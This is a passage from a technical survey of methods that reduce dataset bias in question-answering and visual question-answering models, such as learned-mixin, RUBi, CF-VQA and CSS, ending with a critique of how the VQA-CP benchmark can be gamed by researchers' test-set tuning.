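### Two reading-comprehension tests

SQuAD is a dataset of questions about short passages, where the model must pick out the words that answer each question. Adversarial SQuAD adds misleading sentences to the passages, and Clark and colleagues built two bias-only models for it. The general one picks the sentence whose words best match the question, giving rare words more weight. The tailored one does the same but ignores pronouns and numbers, because the misleading sentences never repeat the ones in the question.

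For the other test, TriviaQA-CP, they sorted the questions of an existing dataset into those about people, those about places and the rest. They trained a model without the place questions and tested it on them, then did the same with the questions about people. The bias-only model saw only which words in the passage named a person, a place or some other kind of entity. When the training data had no place questions, this model could learn that places are seldom the answer.

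The SQuAD rows of the table give F1, a score for overlap with the correct answer, and the TriviaQA rows give the percentage of exact matches.

| Test data | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Bias product | Learned-mixin | LMH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial SQuAD, tailored bias-only model | 42.54 | 41.55 | 47.17 | 42.25 | 51.84 |
| Ordinary SQuAD, tailored | 80.61 | 80.59 | 78.63 | 80.39 | 75.94 |
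| Adversarial SQuAD, general bias-only model | 42.54 | 42.74 | 44.41 | 42.00 | 48.30 |
| Ordinary SQuAD, general | 80.61 | 80.51 | 78.22 | 80.46 | 74.14 |
| TriviaQA-CP, places | 41.23 | 40.14 | 44.42 | 41.15 | 47.77 |
| In-domain TriviaQA, no places in training | 59.27 | 59.18 | 60.02 | 61.64 | 57.74 |
| TriviaQA-CP, people | 39.69 | 39.96 | 40.58 | 41.31 | 44.37 |
| In-domain TriviaQA, no people in training | 55.26 | 55.38 | 55.20 | 56.08 | 54.83 |

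LMH did best on all four out-of-distribution tests. Its largest gain, 9.3 points on Adversarial SQuAD, depended on knowing how the misleading sentences were written. With the general bias-only model, the gain was 5.8 points and the loss on ordinary SQuAD was larger.

The gain was smaller on people than on places. Clark and colleagues suggest that the main model has trouble telling people from organisations, so it may never learn a strong prior against people.

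### When the trust weight helps

With the trust weight alone and no penalty, learned-mixin beat the bias product on VQA-CP and on the TriviaQA questions about people, but not on the other text tests. With the penalty, it beat the bias product on every test except HANS.

LMH may have succeeded partly because most of these tests reward a model for avoiding the usual answer. On VQA-CP, the common training answers are mostly wrong. On TriviaQA-CP, every correct answer is of a kind missing from the training questions. LMH's large trust weights can reverse the training prior in the main model, which raises the score on such tests. HANS is different because shared words still indicate the right answer for half the pairs.

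On HANS, however, LMH changed BERT too little. Perhaps BERT could often detect sentence pairs whose shared words were misleading, since doing so is close to the task. Learned-mixin can then lower the bias model's weight on those pairs, so they affect the main model little more than they would in ordinary training. The same pairs have a much larger effect with the bias product.

The trust weight can also make up for a bias-only model that is too weak. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, trained BERT only on the 28,263 SQuAD questions whose answer was in the first sentence of the passage. BERT's F1 on the ordinary development set was 37.5, compared with 85.1 after training on the same number of randomly chosen questions. The bias product raised the score to 42.2, and learned-mixin raised it to 81.6 without the entropy penalty.

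| Training method | Answer in first sentence | Answer in a later sentence | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.8 | 12.1 | 37.5 |
| Bias product | 87.1 | 18.7 | 42.2 |
| Learned-mixin | 85.2 | 79.8 | 81.6 |

This is the strongest result for learned-mixin on text, and its score barely fell on the questions that the bias answered correctly. But the comparison puts the bias product at a disadvantage. In Ko and colleagues' formula, the bias-only model adds 1 to the log-score of each word in the first sentence and 0 to the rest. The bias product therefore treats a first-sentence word as only *e*, or about 2.7, times as likely to be the answer as a word elsewhere, even though the answer was always in the first sentence in the training data. Learned-mixin's average trust weight was 7.42, which raises that factor to about 1,700.

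The weight probably helped by making the bias-only model strong enough, since the training data contained no exceptions to the bias for it to identify. The same may be true on VQA-CP, where learned-mixin, unlike the bias product, could undo the softening of the bias-only model.

The method also depended on the right bias-only model. When Ko and colleagues based that model on the frequency of answers at each word position instead of in each sentence, learned-mixin scored only 38.6. When they trained on all of SQuAD, where answers occur throughout the passage, BERT scored 88.4 with learned-mixin and 88.6 without it.

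### The cost on in-domain data

On ordinary SQuAD, LMH's score fell from 80.6 to 75.9 with the tailored bias-only model. On TriviaQA, it lost 1.5 points or less. For VQA, Clark and colleagues trained new copies of UpDn on VQA v2 and tested them on its validation set. Ordinary training scored 63.38%, learned-mixin 63.26% and LMH 56.35%, so learned-mixin seems to lose almost no accuracy, while LMH loses seven points. But these copies are not the models they tested on VQA-CP.

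In a 2020 paper, Clark and colleagues avoided this problem by testing one model on both kinds of data. They held back 40,000 examples from the VQA-CP training set and trained LXMERT on the rest, with and without a ready-made bias-only model in the ensemble.

| LXMERT trained on VQA-CP | VQA-CP test | Held-back training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.65% | 76.95% |
| Ensemble with a ready-made bias-only model | 70.32% | 70.78% |
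| Ensemble that finds the bias itself | 68.44% | 74.03% |

The ready-made bias-only model brought a gain of 12.7 points and a loss of 6.2. Their newer method, in the last row, gained 10.8 points and lost 2.9, so a large improvement on VQA-CP can come with a smaller loss than the ready-made model's.

In 2019, Clark and colleagues gave two explanations for the in-domain losses: the bias is useful on in-domain data, and removing it effectively shrinks the training data.

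Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, examined the second explanation with a bias product trained on MNLI. Most of its in-domain loss came from examples that the biased model could solve. Adding the biased model back at test time restored ordinary BERT's in-domain accuracy, but also its poor performance on HANS. These results fit both the idea of a smaller training set and the simpler idea that the main model lacks a useful prior, because adding the biased model back would make up for either.

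Their results on Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, give some further support. A biased model that looked only at shared words gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of the Quora training examples, compared with 12% in MNLI. If debiasing shrinks the training data, it should therefore do more damage on Quora. With learned-mixin, accuracy on Quora pairs with the same meaning fell by 11 points, while in-domain accuracy on MNLI held up when Utama and colleagues used the same shared-word features.

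### Without tuning on the test set

Utama and colleagues also tested learned-mixin on more text tasks. They used default values of λ for most of the test sets, which had no development data for choosing it. They compared learned-mixin with the bias product and with their own method, confidence regularisation, which trains an ordinary model and then trains a second model to copy its probabilities, after evening them out on examples that a biased model finds easy. The second model can still learn from those examples but is trained to be less confident about them.

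The table gives accuracy for BERT, averaged over five runs. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset, and its symmetric version is built so that a claim's wording does not reveal the label. The "hard" MNLI examples are those a model cannot solve from the second sentence alone. PAWS contains pairs of questions that use nearly the same words but mostly differ in meaning.

| Test data | Ordinary training | Bias product | LMH | Confidence regularisation |
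|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 61.1% | 69.2% | 64.9% | 69.1% |
| FEVER, symmetric | 57.9% | 61.7% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| FEVER, in-domain | 85.8% | 83.3% | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| MNLI, hard | 76.8% | 79.8% | 79.2% | 78.3% |
| MNLI, in-domain | 84.3% | 83.5% | 80.5% | 84.6% |
| PAWS, different meaning | 9.8% | 49.9% | 51.7% | 19.8% |
| PAWS, same meaning | 96.9% | 71.0% | 69.7% | 91.0% |
| Quora, same meaning | 88.4% | 80.8% | 77.5% | 85.0% |

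With default settings, LMH lost its advantage over the bias product. It led only on the PAWS pairs with different meanings, by less than the variation between runs, and it usually lost more in-domain accuracy. This makes the tuning on test data in the 2019 experiments look more important, at least for text. Confidence regularisation avoided in-domain losses on FEVER and MNLI, but it corrected much less of the bias on PAWS.

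### Does less bias mean better answers elsewhere?

In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) measured reliance on a bias directly. They split SQuAD questions into two groups by a single feature, such as whether the answer was close to a word from the question. They compared a model's accuracy on the two groups, allowing for random variation. A large difference suggests that the model relies on that feature, though some questions are also harder for people.

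They trained BERT with LMH against six such biases, one at a time. Of the three methods they tried, LMH reduced the difference most on average. Only the simplest method, which repeated examples from the smaller group until the groups were equal in size, reduced it for every bias.

LMH also lowered F1 by an average of 5.3 points on three other question-answering datasets. Repeating examples lowered it by 0.5, while confidence regularisation raised it by 2.3. Most of LMH's drop came from Natural Questions, where F1 fell by between 6 and 21 points depending on the bias. On AdversarialQA, whose questions people wrote to fool a model, the average change was close to zero.

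The losses do not necessarily mean LMH made BERT worse at reading. Mikula and colleagues found that models trained on other datasets relied on many of the same features, so these features may be useful on those datasets too. If so, a method that removes a shared bias could lose accuracy on a new dataset for the same reason it loses accuracy in-domain. A gain on a new dataset is also weak evidence that a model has stopped using a bias. In one case, confidence regularisation raised the average score on the other datasets by 2.8 points while reliance on the targeted feature increased.

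In their experiments, the method also took work to set up. Their bias-only models were neural networks that often gave probabilities close to 1, which pushed the main model away from correct answers, so they had to scale these probabilities down. The best λ was 0.4, whereas Clark and colleagues had used 2.0 on Adversarial SQuAD. Training took about 3.5 times as long as usual. They ran each experiment only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

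### Does the bias leave the model's internal features?

A model can stop giving biased answers but still encode the information behind them. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal features. One probe predicted whether all the words in the second sentence of a pair also occurred in the first. They tested the bias product, debiased focal loss and confidence regularisation, but not learned-mixin.

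On MNLI, the probe was right 88.8% of the time for ordinary BERT and between 90.9% and 93.6% of the time for the debiased models. The models that improved most on HANS also tended to have features that revealed the most about shared words. This information became even easier to extract when Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened the focal loss. The pattern was weaker on SNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, where two of the debiased models revealed less about shared words than ordinary BERT did.

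Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, found the same on MNLI for reweighting, the bias product and confidence regularisation. They concluded that these methods change how a model uses biased features to choose a label but do not remove them. Their method trains BERT to give similar internal features to examples that share a label but differ in the biased pattern. It lowered the probe's accuracy to 85.4%, so debiasing does not have to make the bias easier to extract.

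More information about the bias is not necessarily a fault, because a model may need to detect that two sentences share their words in order to check the word order more carefully. A probe shows only that the information is present, not how the model uses it. Learned-mixin might well increase this information too, because its trust weight depends on features that indicate when the bias is reliable.

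## What other methods try to make models use the image?

Learned-mixin changes only the training loss. Between 2018 and 2021, other researchers also changed the model's architecture, the features it computes from the question, its training examples, or the way it chooses an answer at test time. Most of them used the UpDn model and the VQA-CP v2 dataset, on which UpDn scores between 38% and 40% with ordinary training. On the same test in 2019, learned-mixin scored 48.69% and LMH scored 52.05%.

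### Separating what the model sees from what it may answer

Agrawal and colleagues introduced a model called GVQA (Grounded VQA) together with VQA-CP. They reasoned that a question indicates both what to look for in the image and what kind of answer to give. An ordinary network processes both together, so it can learn that "white" is a plausible colour for a plate and answer "white" whatever the plate looks like. GVQA handles them in separate parts. For "What color is the dog?", it works as follows.

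1. A rule deletes the question type and leaves "dog". A network with attention uses this word to pick out part of the photograph, and about 2,000 small classifiers detect concepts there, such as "black", "dog" and "furry".
2. Another network reads the whole question and predicts which of 50 groups of answers is the right one, in this case colours.
3. A final network combines the two results and outputs "black", the only detected concept that is a colour.

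The model handles yes/no questions differently. For "Is the person wearing shorts?", a rule extracts "shorts", and the model checks whether the classifiers found any shorts.

Agrawal and colleagues built GVQA from the stacked attention network SAN. In their 2018 results, GVQA scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 24.96% for SAN. Almost all of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 38% to 58%. On "other" questions, accuracy rose by only 0.4 points.

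They also replaced individual parts of GVQA and measured accuracy on VQA-CP v1. Replacing the rule that extracts words like "shorts" with a trained network lowered accuracy from 39.23% to 27.28%. Giving the visual part the whole question lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. So most of the benefit came from turning yes/no questions into a search for a named concept.

GVQA's design lets a researcher read the detected concepts and find out which part made a mistake. But GVQA scored 3.8 points lower than SAN on VQA v2. Plain UpDn, which has no protection against language priors, beats GVQA on VQA-CP by about eight points, so better visual features helped more than GVQA's architecture did.

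### Hiding the answer from the question features

A model cannot guess from the question if its question features contain no clue to the answer. Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, tried to remove such clues by training the main model against an opponent. The opponent is a small question-only network that receives the main model's question features and learns to predict the answer from them. Meanwhile, the part of the main model that produces these features (the question encoder) learns to make the opponent fail:

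$$\min_{\text{main model}}\; \max_{\text{opponent}}\; L_{\text{VQA}} - \lambda L_{\text{Q}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{VQA}}$ is the main model's loss, $L_{\text{Q}}$ is the opponent's loss, and λ controls how strongly the opponent affects training. The method computes the gradient that would improve the opponent and reverses its sign before passing it to the question encoder, so each step makes the encoder's features less useful for guessing the answer from the question alone.

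If λ is too large, the encoder loses even the information that a "What color" question should be answered with a colour. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore added a second term, which rewards the encoder when the question-only prediction is uncertain and the main model's prediction is confident. The model can still learn that the sky is usually blue, as long as the image makes its prediction more certain.

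The opponent alone raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.74% to 40.08%, and both terms together raised it to 41.17%. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose by 23 points, but accuracy on "other" questions fell by almost 11. SAN gained more overall, going from 24.96% to 33.29%.

Grand and Belinkov's *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* (2019) examined the side effects of using the opponent without the second term. On VQA-CP v2, the opponent lowered the score of their version of UpDn from 38.80% to 36.33%. The reversed gradients made training very noisy, and some runs with strong settings never converged. Leaving the reversal off for the first 2,000 training steps and then strengthening it over the next 4,000 raised the score to 42.33%.

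Even with this schedule, accuracy on held-back training examples fell from 67.76% to 56.90%. On the original VQA v2 data it fell by 11 points, while Ramakrishnan and colleagues had reported a loss of less than one point. Grand and Belinkov could not fully explain the difference. Both groups chose their settings based on accuracy on the VQA-CP test set, which has no matching validation set.

The errors suggest that the method removed useful information too. One model answered "beach" when asked which animal was in the picture. Another mistake was on a question about the colour of mustard, where knowing the usual answer would have helped. On VQA-CP v1, accuracy on "what color is the" questions fell from 48% to 21%, while on "is there a" questions it rose from 17% to 93%. A model could score well on the "is there a" questions just by learning to prefer "yes", because "no" was right for about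 90% of them in training and the test set reverses this.

Learned-mixin removes the incentive to use the prior rather than erasing information from the question features, so the encoder can keep whatever else the question contains.

### RUBi's mask

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, in *RUBi* (2019), kept the question-only network but dropped the contest. Their network reads the question and produces a mask, which is a number between 0 and 1 for each possible answer. During training, the mask multiplies the main model's scores:

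$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}\big(z \odot \sigma(r)\big),$$

where *z* is the main model's scores, *r* is the question-only network's output, σ is the sigmoid, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. At test time, the main model answers without the mask.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is "What color is the banana?" and the mask for "yellow" is 0.8, with lower values for the other colours. If the banana is yellow, the mask raises the probability of the correct answer from 80% to 94% and lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.06. If the banana is green, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. The main model therefore learns less from yellow bananas and more from green ones.

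RUBi has the same aim as learned-mixin, but its question-only network reads the whole question, so it can learn that bananas are usually yellow, which a table of 65 question types cannot express. The network also trains alongside the main model instead of being frozen beforehand. RUBi's mask is the same for every photograph paired with a given question, but learned-mixin's trust weight also depends on the image, so it can fall when a photograph suggests an exception.

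Multiplying scores is also less reliable than adding log-probabilities. Suppose the main model gives both yellow and green a score of 2, and the masks are 0.8 for yellow and 0.2 for green. The masked scores are 1.6 and 0.4, so yellow gets a probability of 77%. If both scores were −2, green would get 77% with the same masks.

If all the scores are zero, as in an untrained model, the mask has no effect on the prediction. In the earlier sports example, where 80% of the answers are "tennis", suppose the mask is 0.8 for tennis. The average first push on the tennis score is then 0.8 × (0.80 − 0.33) = 0.37, compared with 0.47 in ordinary training and zero with the bias product. RUBi's main model therefore still starts by learning the prior, only a little more slowly than in ordinary training.

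This may be one reason why RUBi gained less than learned-mixin. RUBi raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.74% to 44.23%. The gain was larger on a simpler base model that Cadene and colleagues designed, from 38.46% to 47.11%, but accuracy on VQA v2 fell by about two points. Part of that gain did not require a mask, since the same base model scored 42.11% when trained on a sample in which each question type had evenly spread answers.

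### Weights that depend on the question

Reweighting by 1 − *b*, where *b* is the probability that a bias-only model gives to the correct answer, gained less than a point in Clark and colleagues' 2019 experiments. Liang, Hu and Zhu (2021), in *LPF*, got far more from nearly the same formula. They multiplied the loss on each example by

$$\beta = (1-\alpha)^{\gamma},$$

where α is the probability that a question-only network gives to the correct answer and γ controls how sharply the weight falls. This network trains together with the main model, as in RUBi, but its prediction affects only the weight. The main model's own prediction enters the loss unchanged.

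| Weight on each example | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 39.49% | 63.48% |
| From answer frequencies per question type, γ = 1 | 40.04% | not reported |
| From the question-only network, γ = 1 | 51.57% | 62.63% |
| From the question-only network, γ = 5 | 55.34% | 55.01% |

The second row nearly reproduces the 40.06% that Clark and colleagues got from reweighting. Replacing the frequency table with a trained network added 11.5 points at the same γ. The network uses more of the question than the table does, and its estimates change during training. The experiment does not show which of these differences mattered. Accuracy on yes/no questions roughly doubled, to 87%, while accuracy on number questions stayed at 12%.

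Raising γ to 5 probably overcorrects. In the sports example, a tennis photograph would have a weight of 0.2⁵, or 0.0003, while a skiing photograph would have a weight of 0.59. Tennis examples would make up 0.2% of the total weight, although they are 80% of the data. A main model that ignored the image would learn that tennis is almost never the answer. The loss of 8.5 points on VQA v2 fits this explanation.

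Like simpler reweighting, LPF uses only the biased model's probability for the correct answer, whereas learned-mixin uses its probabilities for all the answers.

### Subtracting the question's effect at test time

RUBi and learned-mixin both discard the biased model after training. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2021) argues that this wastes information, because a question-only network learns useful knowledge, such as that "what color" calls for a colour, along with harmful associations, such as linking bananas to yellow. The paper's method, CF-VQA, keeps the question-only network at test time and subtracts its effect.

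They describe this as a counterfactual question: what would the model answer if it had read the question but could not use the image? The difference between its actual output and this imagined output should be what the image contributed. With $z_q$ for the question-only score of an answer and $z_k$ for the main model's score, the simpler version of the method trains the combination

$$h = \log \sigma(z_q + z_k)$$

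and then, at test time, picks the answer with the highest value of

$$\log \sigma(z_q + z_k) - \log \sigma(z_q + c).$$

The number *c* stands in for the main model's score when there is no image. It is the same for every answer, and the method learns it during training. (The full version adds a network that sees only the image, but this made no difference to UpDn's overall score.)

With UpDn, CF-VQA scored 53.55% on VQA-CP and 63.54% on VQA v2, the latter about the same as ordinary training. It is the only method in this section that gained more than ten points on VQA-CP without losing any on VQA v2. When Niu and colleagues answered with only the main part of the same trained model, as learned-mixin does, it scored 47.29% on VQA-CP, so the subtraction added about six points. Adding the subtraction to RUBi, on RUBi's own base model, raised accuracy from 47.11% to 54.69%.

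Keeping the question-only network does seem to help the model answer in the right form. When asked "Is this room large or small?", RUBi answered "yes", while CF-VQA answered "small". But nearly all of the six-point gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 72% to 91%, while accuracy on number questions stayed at 13%.

The formula suggests why yes/no questions gain so much. Suppose the question-only network gives "no" a score of 2 and "yes" a score of −2, and *c* is zero. If the main model gives both answers a score of 1, so that the image favours neither, the final values are 0.08 for "no" and 0.81 for "yes". The curve of log σ is flat for high scores, so the image can add little to an answer that the question already makes likely. In this example "no" can never exceed 0.13, however clearly the photograph supports it, so the method picks "yes" whenever the main model scores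 it above about 0.15.

The subtraction can favour the less common answer more than the image justifies. This helps on VQA-CP, where the most common training answer is usually wrong at test time. On VQA v2, answers to yes/no questions are much more evenly balanced, so the question-only scores should be closer together and the effect weaker.

The choice of *c* also matters. On RUBi's base model, CF-VQA scored 55.05% with the same *c* for every answer. When Niu and colleagues instead used values that followed the training frequencies, accuracy fell to 38.06%, no better than ordinary training.

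### Training on images with the evidence removed

A model that answers "green" to "What color is the man's tie?" should stop giving that answer when the tie is hidden. In 2020, Chen and colleagues used this idea to create extra training examples, with a method called counterfactual samples synthesizing (CSS). For each existing training example, CSS hides either part of the image or part of the question.

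1. Find the nouns in the question and answer, and select the detected objects whose labels are closest to them in meaning.
2. Use the model's gradients to estimate how much each of these objects contributes to the correct answer.
3. Take the objects with the largest contributions until they account for more than 65% of the total, on an exponential scale. These are the critical objects.
4. Show the current model only the critical objects, and note its top few answers.
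5. Make a new example from the original question and the image without the critical objects. Its correct answers are the original ones, minus any that the model gave in step 4.

If the model recognises the green tie in step 4, the new example trains the model to treat "green" as wrong when the tie is missing. Often no correct answer remains, and the training target is zero for every entry on the list. The version for questions similarly replaces critical words such as "tie" with a mask but keeps the question type, so that the model learns to attend to the rest of the question.

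CSS needs no new human annotation and works with any training loss, but how much it helps depends heavily on the loss. On VQA-CP, it raised the accuracy of plain UpDn from 39.68% to only 41.16%. With the bias product it raised accuracy from 39.86% to 48.32%, and with LMH it reached 58.95%, a record in 2020. Many later papers therefore report CSS together with LMH.

With the bias product, accuracy on yes/no questions rose by 28 points, while accuracy on "other" questions did not change. This raises doubt about whether the model mainly learned to look at the right objects, since that should also have made it better at naming them and their colours. Much of the gain may instead come from the zero targets, which lower the scores of answers that the model already favours.

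It is unclear how much CSS reduces in-domain accuracy. Niu and colleagues list a VQA v2 score of 59.91% for CSS, while Han and colleagues measured 53.15% when they ran it with LMH and 59.21% with plain UpDn. The 59.91% figure may therefore be for CSS without LMH.

*Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) added a contrastive loss, which trains the model to give similar features to some examples and different features to others. An example about a green tie should have features similar to those of other "what color" examples whose answer is "green", and different from those of copies of those examples with the critical object or word hidden. The earlier version trained the model only on which answers were right for each example separately.

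Some other methods of the time paired training questions with the wrong photographs, and others used maps of where people looked to guide the model's attention.

### Finding the bias without a description of it

All these methods require researchers to know that the bias is in the question. Mixed Capacity Ensembles, a 2020 method by Clark and colleagues, trains a small model and a large one together and does not need this knowledge. For VQA, the large model was LXMERT, and the small one made its predictions from LXMERT's intermediate features, so it could use the image as well as the question.

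If $p_h$ is the large model's output, $p_l$ the small model's, and $p(c)$ the overall frequency of each answer, the combined prediction is

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}\big(\log p_h + \log p_l + \log p(c)\big).$$

The training loss is the loss on this prediction plus 0.2 times the loss of the small model by itself. The extra term encourages the small model to learn any pattern it can. But nothing described so far prevents the large model from learning the same patterns.

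To prevent this, Clark and colleagues refitted the last layer of each model on every batch, so that each model predicted the answer as well as it could alone. If both models have learned that bananas are yellow, both refitted layers confidently predict "yellow", and multiplying their predictions counts the same clue twice. The combined prediction is then overconfident and does badly on green bananas. Training can reduce the resulting loss by removing the clue from one model, and the extra term makes that more likely to be the large model.

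Refitting accounts for most of the method's accuracy gain. Without it, the two models raised LXMERT's accuracy on VQA-CP from 57.65% to only 59.10%, while the full method reached 68.44%. The full method increased LXMERT's training time by about 30%.

The small model has to be the right size. When Clark and colleagues used two models of the same size, the result was often worse than ordinary training. They also set the factor of 0.2 using development data with changed priors. They used the same value for every task, which is some evidence that it would work on a new one, but they developed the method with some knowledge of the test.

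### Making the biased models learn first

Han and colleagues (2021) instead used two descriptions of the bias together, a table of answer frequencies for each question type and a network whose only input is the whole question. In their method, Greedy Gradient Ensemble, the question-only network learns what the table leaves unexplained, and the main model learns what both leave unexplained.

Their method does this by changing the training targets. If *H* is the biased models' total output for an answer, the next model's target for that answer, when it is correct, is

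$$2\,\sigma(-2H),$$

and its target for wrong answers is zero. When *H* is zero, the target is 1, as in ordinary training. The better the biased models predict the correct answer, the lower the target becomes.

In the sports example with only the frequency table, *H* is 0.8 for tennis and 0.1 for skiing, so the targets are 0.34 and 0.90. A main model that ignored the image would learn the average target over all the examples, which is 0.27 for tennis and 0.09 for skiing. Its output for tennis would still be three times its output for skiing, compared with a ratio of eight to one in the data.

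| Version, with UpDn | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.89% |
| All outputs added together, ordinary targets | 35.46% |
| Question-only network | 44.62% |
| Frequency table | 48.27% |
| Both, each with its own target | 57.32% |

The frequency table alone gives about the same score as learned-mixin without its penalty, which uses the same table. The combination gained more than the sum of the two separate gains, mostly on yes/no and number questions. Simply adding the outputs made the model worse than ordinary training, presumably because nothing determines which model should learn the bias. Han and colleagues also tried combining LMH with RUBi. That combination also uses both descriptions, but it scored only 51.54%.

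Unlike learned-mixin, this method has no trust weight that could collapse and no penalty to tune. It still lowered UpDn's in-domain score on VQA v2 from 63.79% to 59.11%, a smaller drop than LMH caused.

### Newer methods on the same benchmark

Researchers continue to publish new methods for VQA-CP. *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trains a student model on a teacher model's answer probabilities, so the student does not have to treat one answer as completely right and the rest as completely wrong. The method reached 71.33% with LXMERT, one point above what Clark and colleagues got in 2020 with LXMERT and a ready-made bias-only model on a slightly smaller test set. *QIRL* (2025) trains a model to judge how the question and the image relate, and adds a module that filters out irrelevant inputs.

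### Knowledge, timing and cost

The table compares what each method requires researchers to know or assume about the bias, when it acts, and its drawbacks. Scores are for UpDn unless the table names another model. Losses are on VQA v2, using a new copy of each model trained on that dataset. The exception is Mixed Capacity Ensembles, whose loss is on examples held out from the VQA-CP training set.

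| Method | What it must know about the bias | When it acts | VQA-CP v2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVQA (2018) | It lies in the question type | Training and test, through the architecture | 31.30% (based on SAN) | 3.8 points; several parts to train separately |
| Adversarial training (2018) | It lies in the question | Training | 41.17% | 0.7 points, or 11 in a later study; unstable training |
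| RUBi (2019) | It lies in the question | Training | 44.23% | 1.9 points on its own base model |
| LMH (2019) | It lies in the question type | Training | 52.05% | 7.0 points; a penalty to tune |
| CSS with LMH (2020) | As for LMH; also needs object labels | Training, through added examples | 58.95% | 3.6 to 10.6 points; a second training pass per example |
| Mixed Capacity Ensembles (2020) | It is simpler than the real task | Training; the small model also rules out answers at test time | 68.44% (LXMERT) | 2.9 points; about 30% more training time |
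| LPF (2021) | It lies in the question | Training | 51.57% (γ = 1), 55.34% (γ = 5) | 0.9 points (γ = 1), 8.5 points (γ = 5) |
| CF-VQA (2021) | It lies in the question | Training and test | 53.55% | No loss; an extra network at test time |
| Greedy Gradient Ensemble (2021) | It lies in the question type and the whole question | Training | 57.32% | 4.7 points |

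## Do gains on VQA-CP show that a model uses the image?

Gains on VQA-CP don't by themselves show that a model uses the image, because a model can gain a great deal by avoiding the answers that were common in training, whatever the photograph shows. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney and colleagues raised three objections to how researchers were using the benchmark by 2020.

- Methods exploit the design of the test set. For each question type, the common training answers are rare in the test set and the rare ones are common, so reversing the training frequencies raises the score.
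- Researchers tune their methods on the test set, because VQA-CP has no validation set.
- Researchers usually check in-domain accuracy by training a second copy of the model on VQA v2. The answers there are more evenly balanced, so a method that reverses the training frequencies has little to reverse. The check can therefore miss the damage that the same method does to the copy trained on VQA-CP.

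To find out how far these practices could inflate a score, they built several baselines of no practical use.

### Random answers that beat trained models

The simplest baseline ignores the image and uses only the first few words of the question. It counts how often each answer occurs with each question type in the training data, then draws an answer at random with probability inversely proportional to that count. If "no" is correct for 90% of the training questions of some type and "yes" for 10%, the baseline answers "yes" 90% of the time. It excludes very rare answers because their inverse counts would be very large, which leaves "yes", "no", "1", "2", "3" and 1,100 others.

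Another baseline is an ordinary UpDn model that outputs its second-ranked answer at test time. The table compares both baselines with unmodified UpDn and with answers drawn at random at their original training frequencies. The last column shows results on examples that Teney and colleagues held out from the VQA-CP training set.

| Method | Yes/no, test | Number, test | Other, test | All, test | All, held-back |
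|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, training frequencies | 25.87% | 9.27% | 2.57% | 10.44% | 37.62% |
| Random, inverted frequencies | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% | 31.81% | 24.35% |
| UpDn | 42.98% | 12.18% | 43.95% | 38.82% | 64.73% |
| UpDn, top answer masked | 82.44% | 27.63% | 22.26% | 40.61% | 30.90% |

On yes/no and number questions, the inverted random answers beat every published method, including LMH, in Teney and colleagues' comparison. They fail on "other" questions because there are too many possible answers to guess the right one by chance.

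A simple classifier can tell with more than 99% accuracy whether a question needs a yes/no, number or other answer. Teney and colleagues pointed out that anyone could therefore use the random answers for yes/no and number questions and a trained model for the rest. With ordinary UpDn as the trained model, the scores in the table imply an overall accuracy of about 56%, four points above LMH's.

Masking UpDn's top answer raises its yes/no accuracy on the test set from 43% to 82% and halves its in-domain accuracy. UpDn's second choice on a yes/no question is nearly always the opposite answer. The two scores add up to 125% because annotators often disagree, and both answers then earn credit. Guessing at random between yes and no would therefore score about half of 125%, or 63%. A method that erased UpDn's prior and taught it nothing about images would gain about 20 points on yes/no questions.

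### Questions with the wrong photograph

The third kind of baseline is closer to the methods that researchers publish. For each training question, Teney and colleagues added a copy with a photograph from some other question, and trained UpDn to give the original answer a low probability on that copy. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{VQA}} + \lambda\, p_c(Q, I'),$$

where $I'$ is the wrong photograph, $p_c$ is the softmax probability of the answer that was correct for the right one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

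A model that answers "tennis" without using the image will give the same answer when paired with the wrong photograph, and the extra term penalises it. The model can avoid the penalty by using the image, but it can also avoid much of it by lowering the scores of common answers. If tennis is the answer to 80% of the "What sport" questions and skiing to 10%, the extra term pushes the tennis score down eight times as often as the skiing score.

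The next table shows the results at two strengths. Teney and colleagues chose λ = 5 for the best test accuracy on "other" questions and λ = 12 for the best overall test accuracy. They deliberately followed the usual practice of tuning on the test set.

| λ | VQA-CP test | Held-back training examples | VQA v2, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary UpDn) | 38.82% | 64.73% | 59.93% |
| 5 | 51.15% | 59.28% | 59.22% |
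| 12 | 55.37% | 54.24% | 57.24% |

At λ = 12, this simple method beats LMH by more than three points. It loses 10.5 points on the held-back examples, but a researcher who retrained on VQA v2 would see a loss of only 2.7 points. At λ = 5, it loses 5.5 points on the held-back examples and 0.7 points with retraining on VQA v2.

Some kinds of damage still show after retraining. Masking the top answer, for example, cuts the VQA v2 score from 59.93% to 31.84%, because it discards good answers on any dataset. The VQA v2 check fails for methods whose effect depends on how skewed the training answers are.

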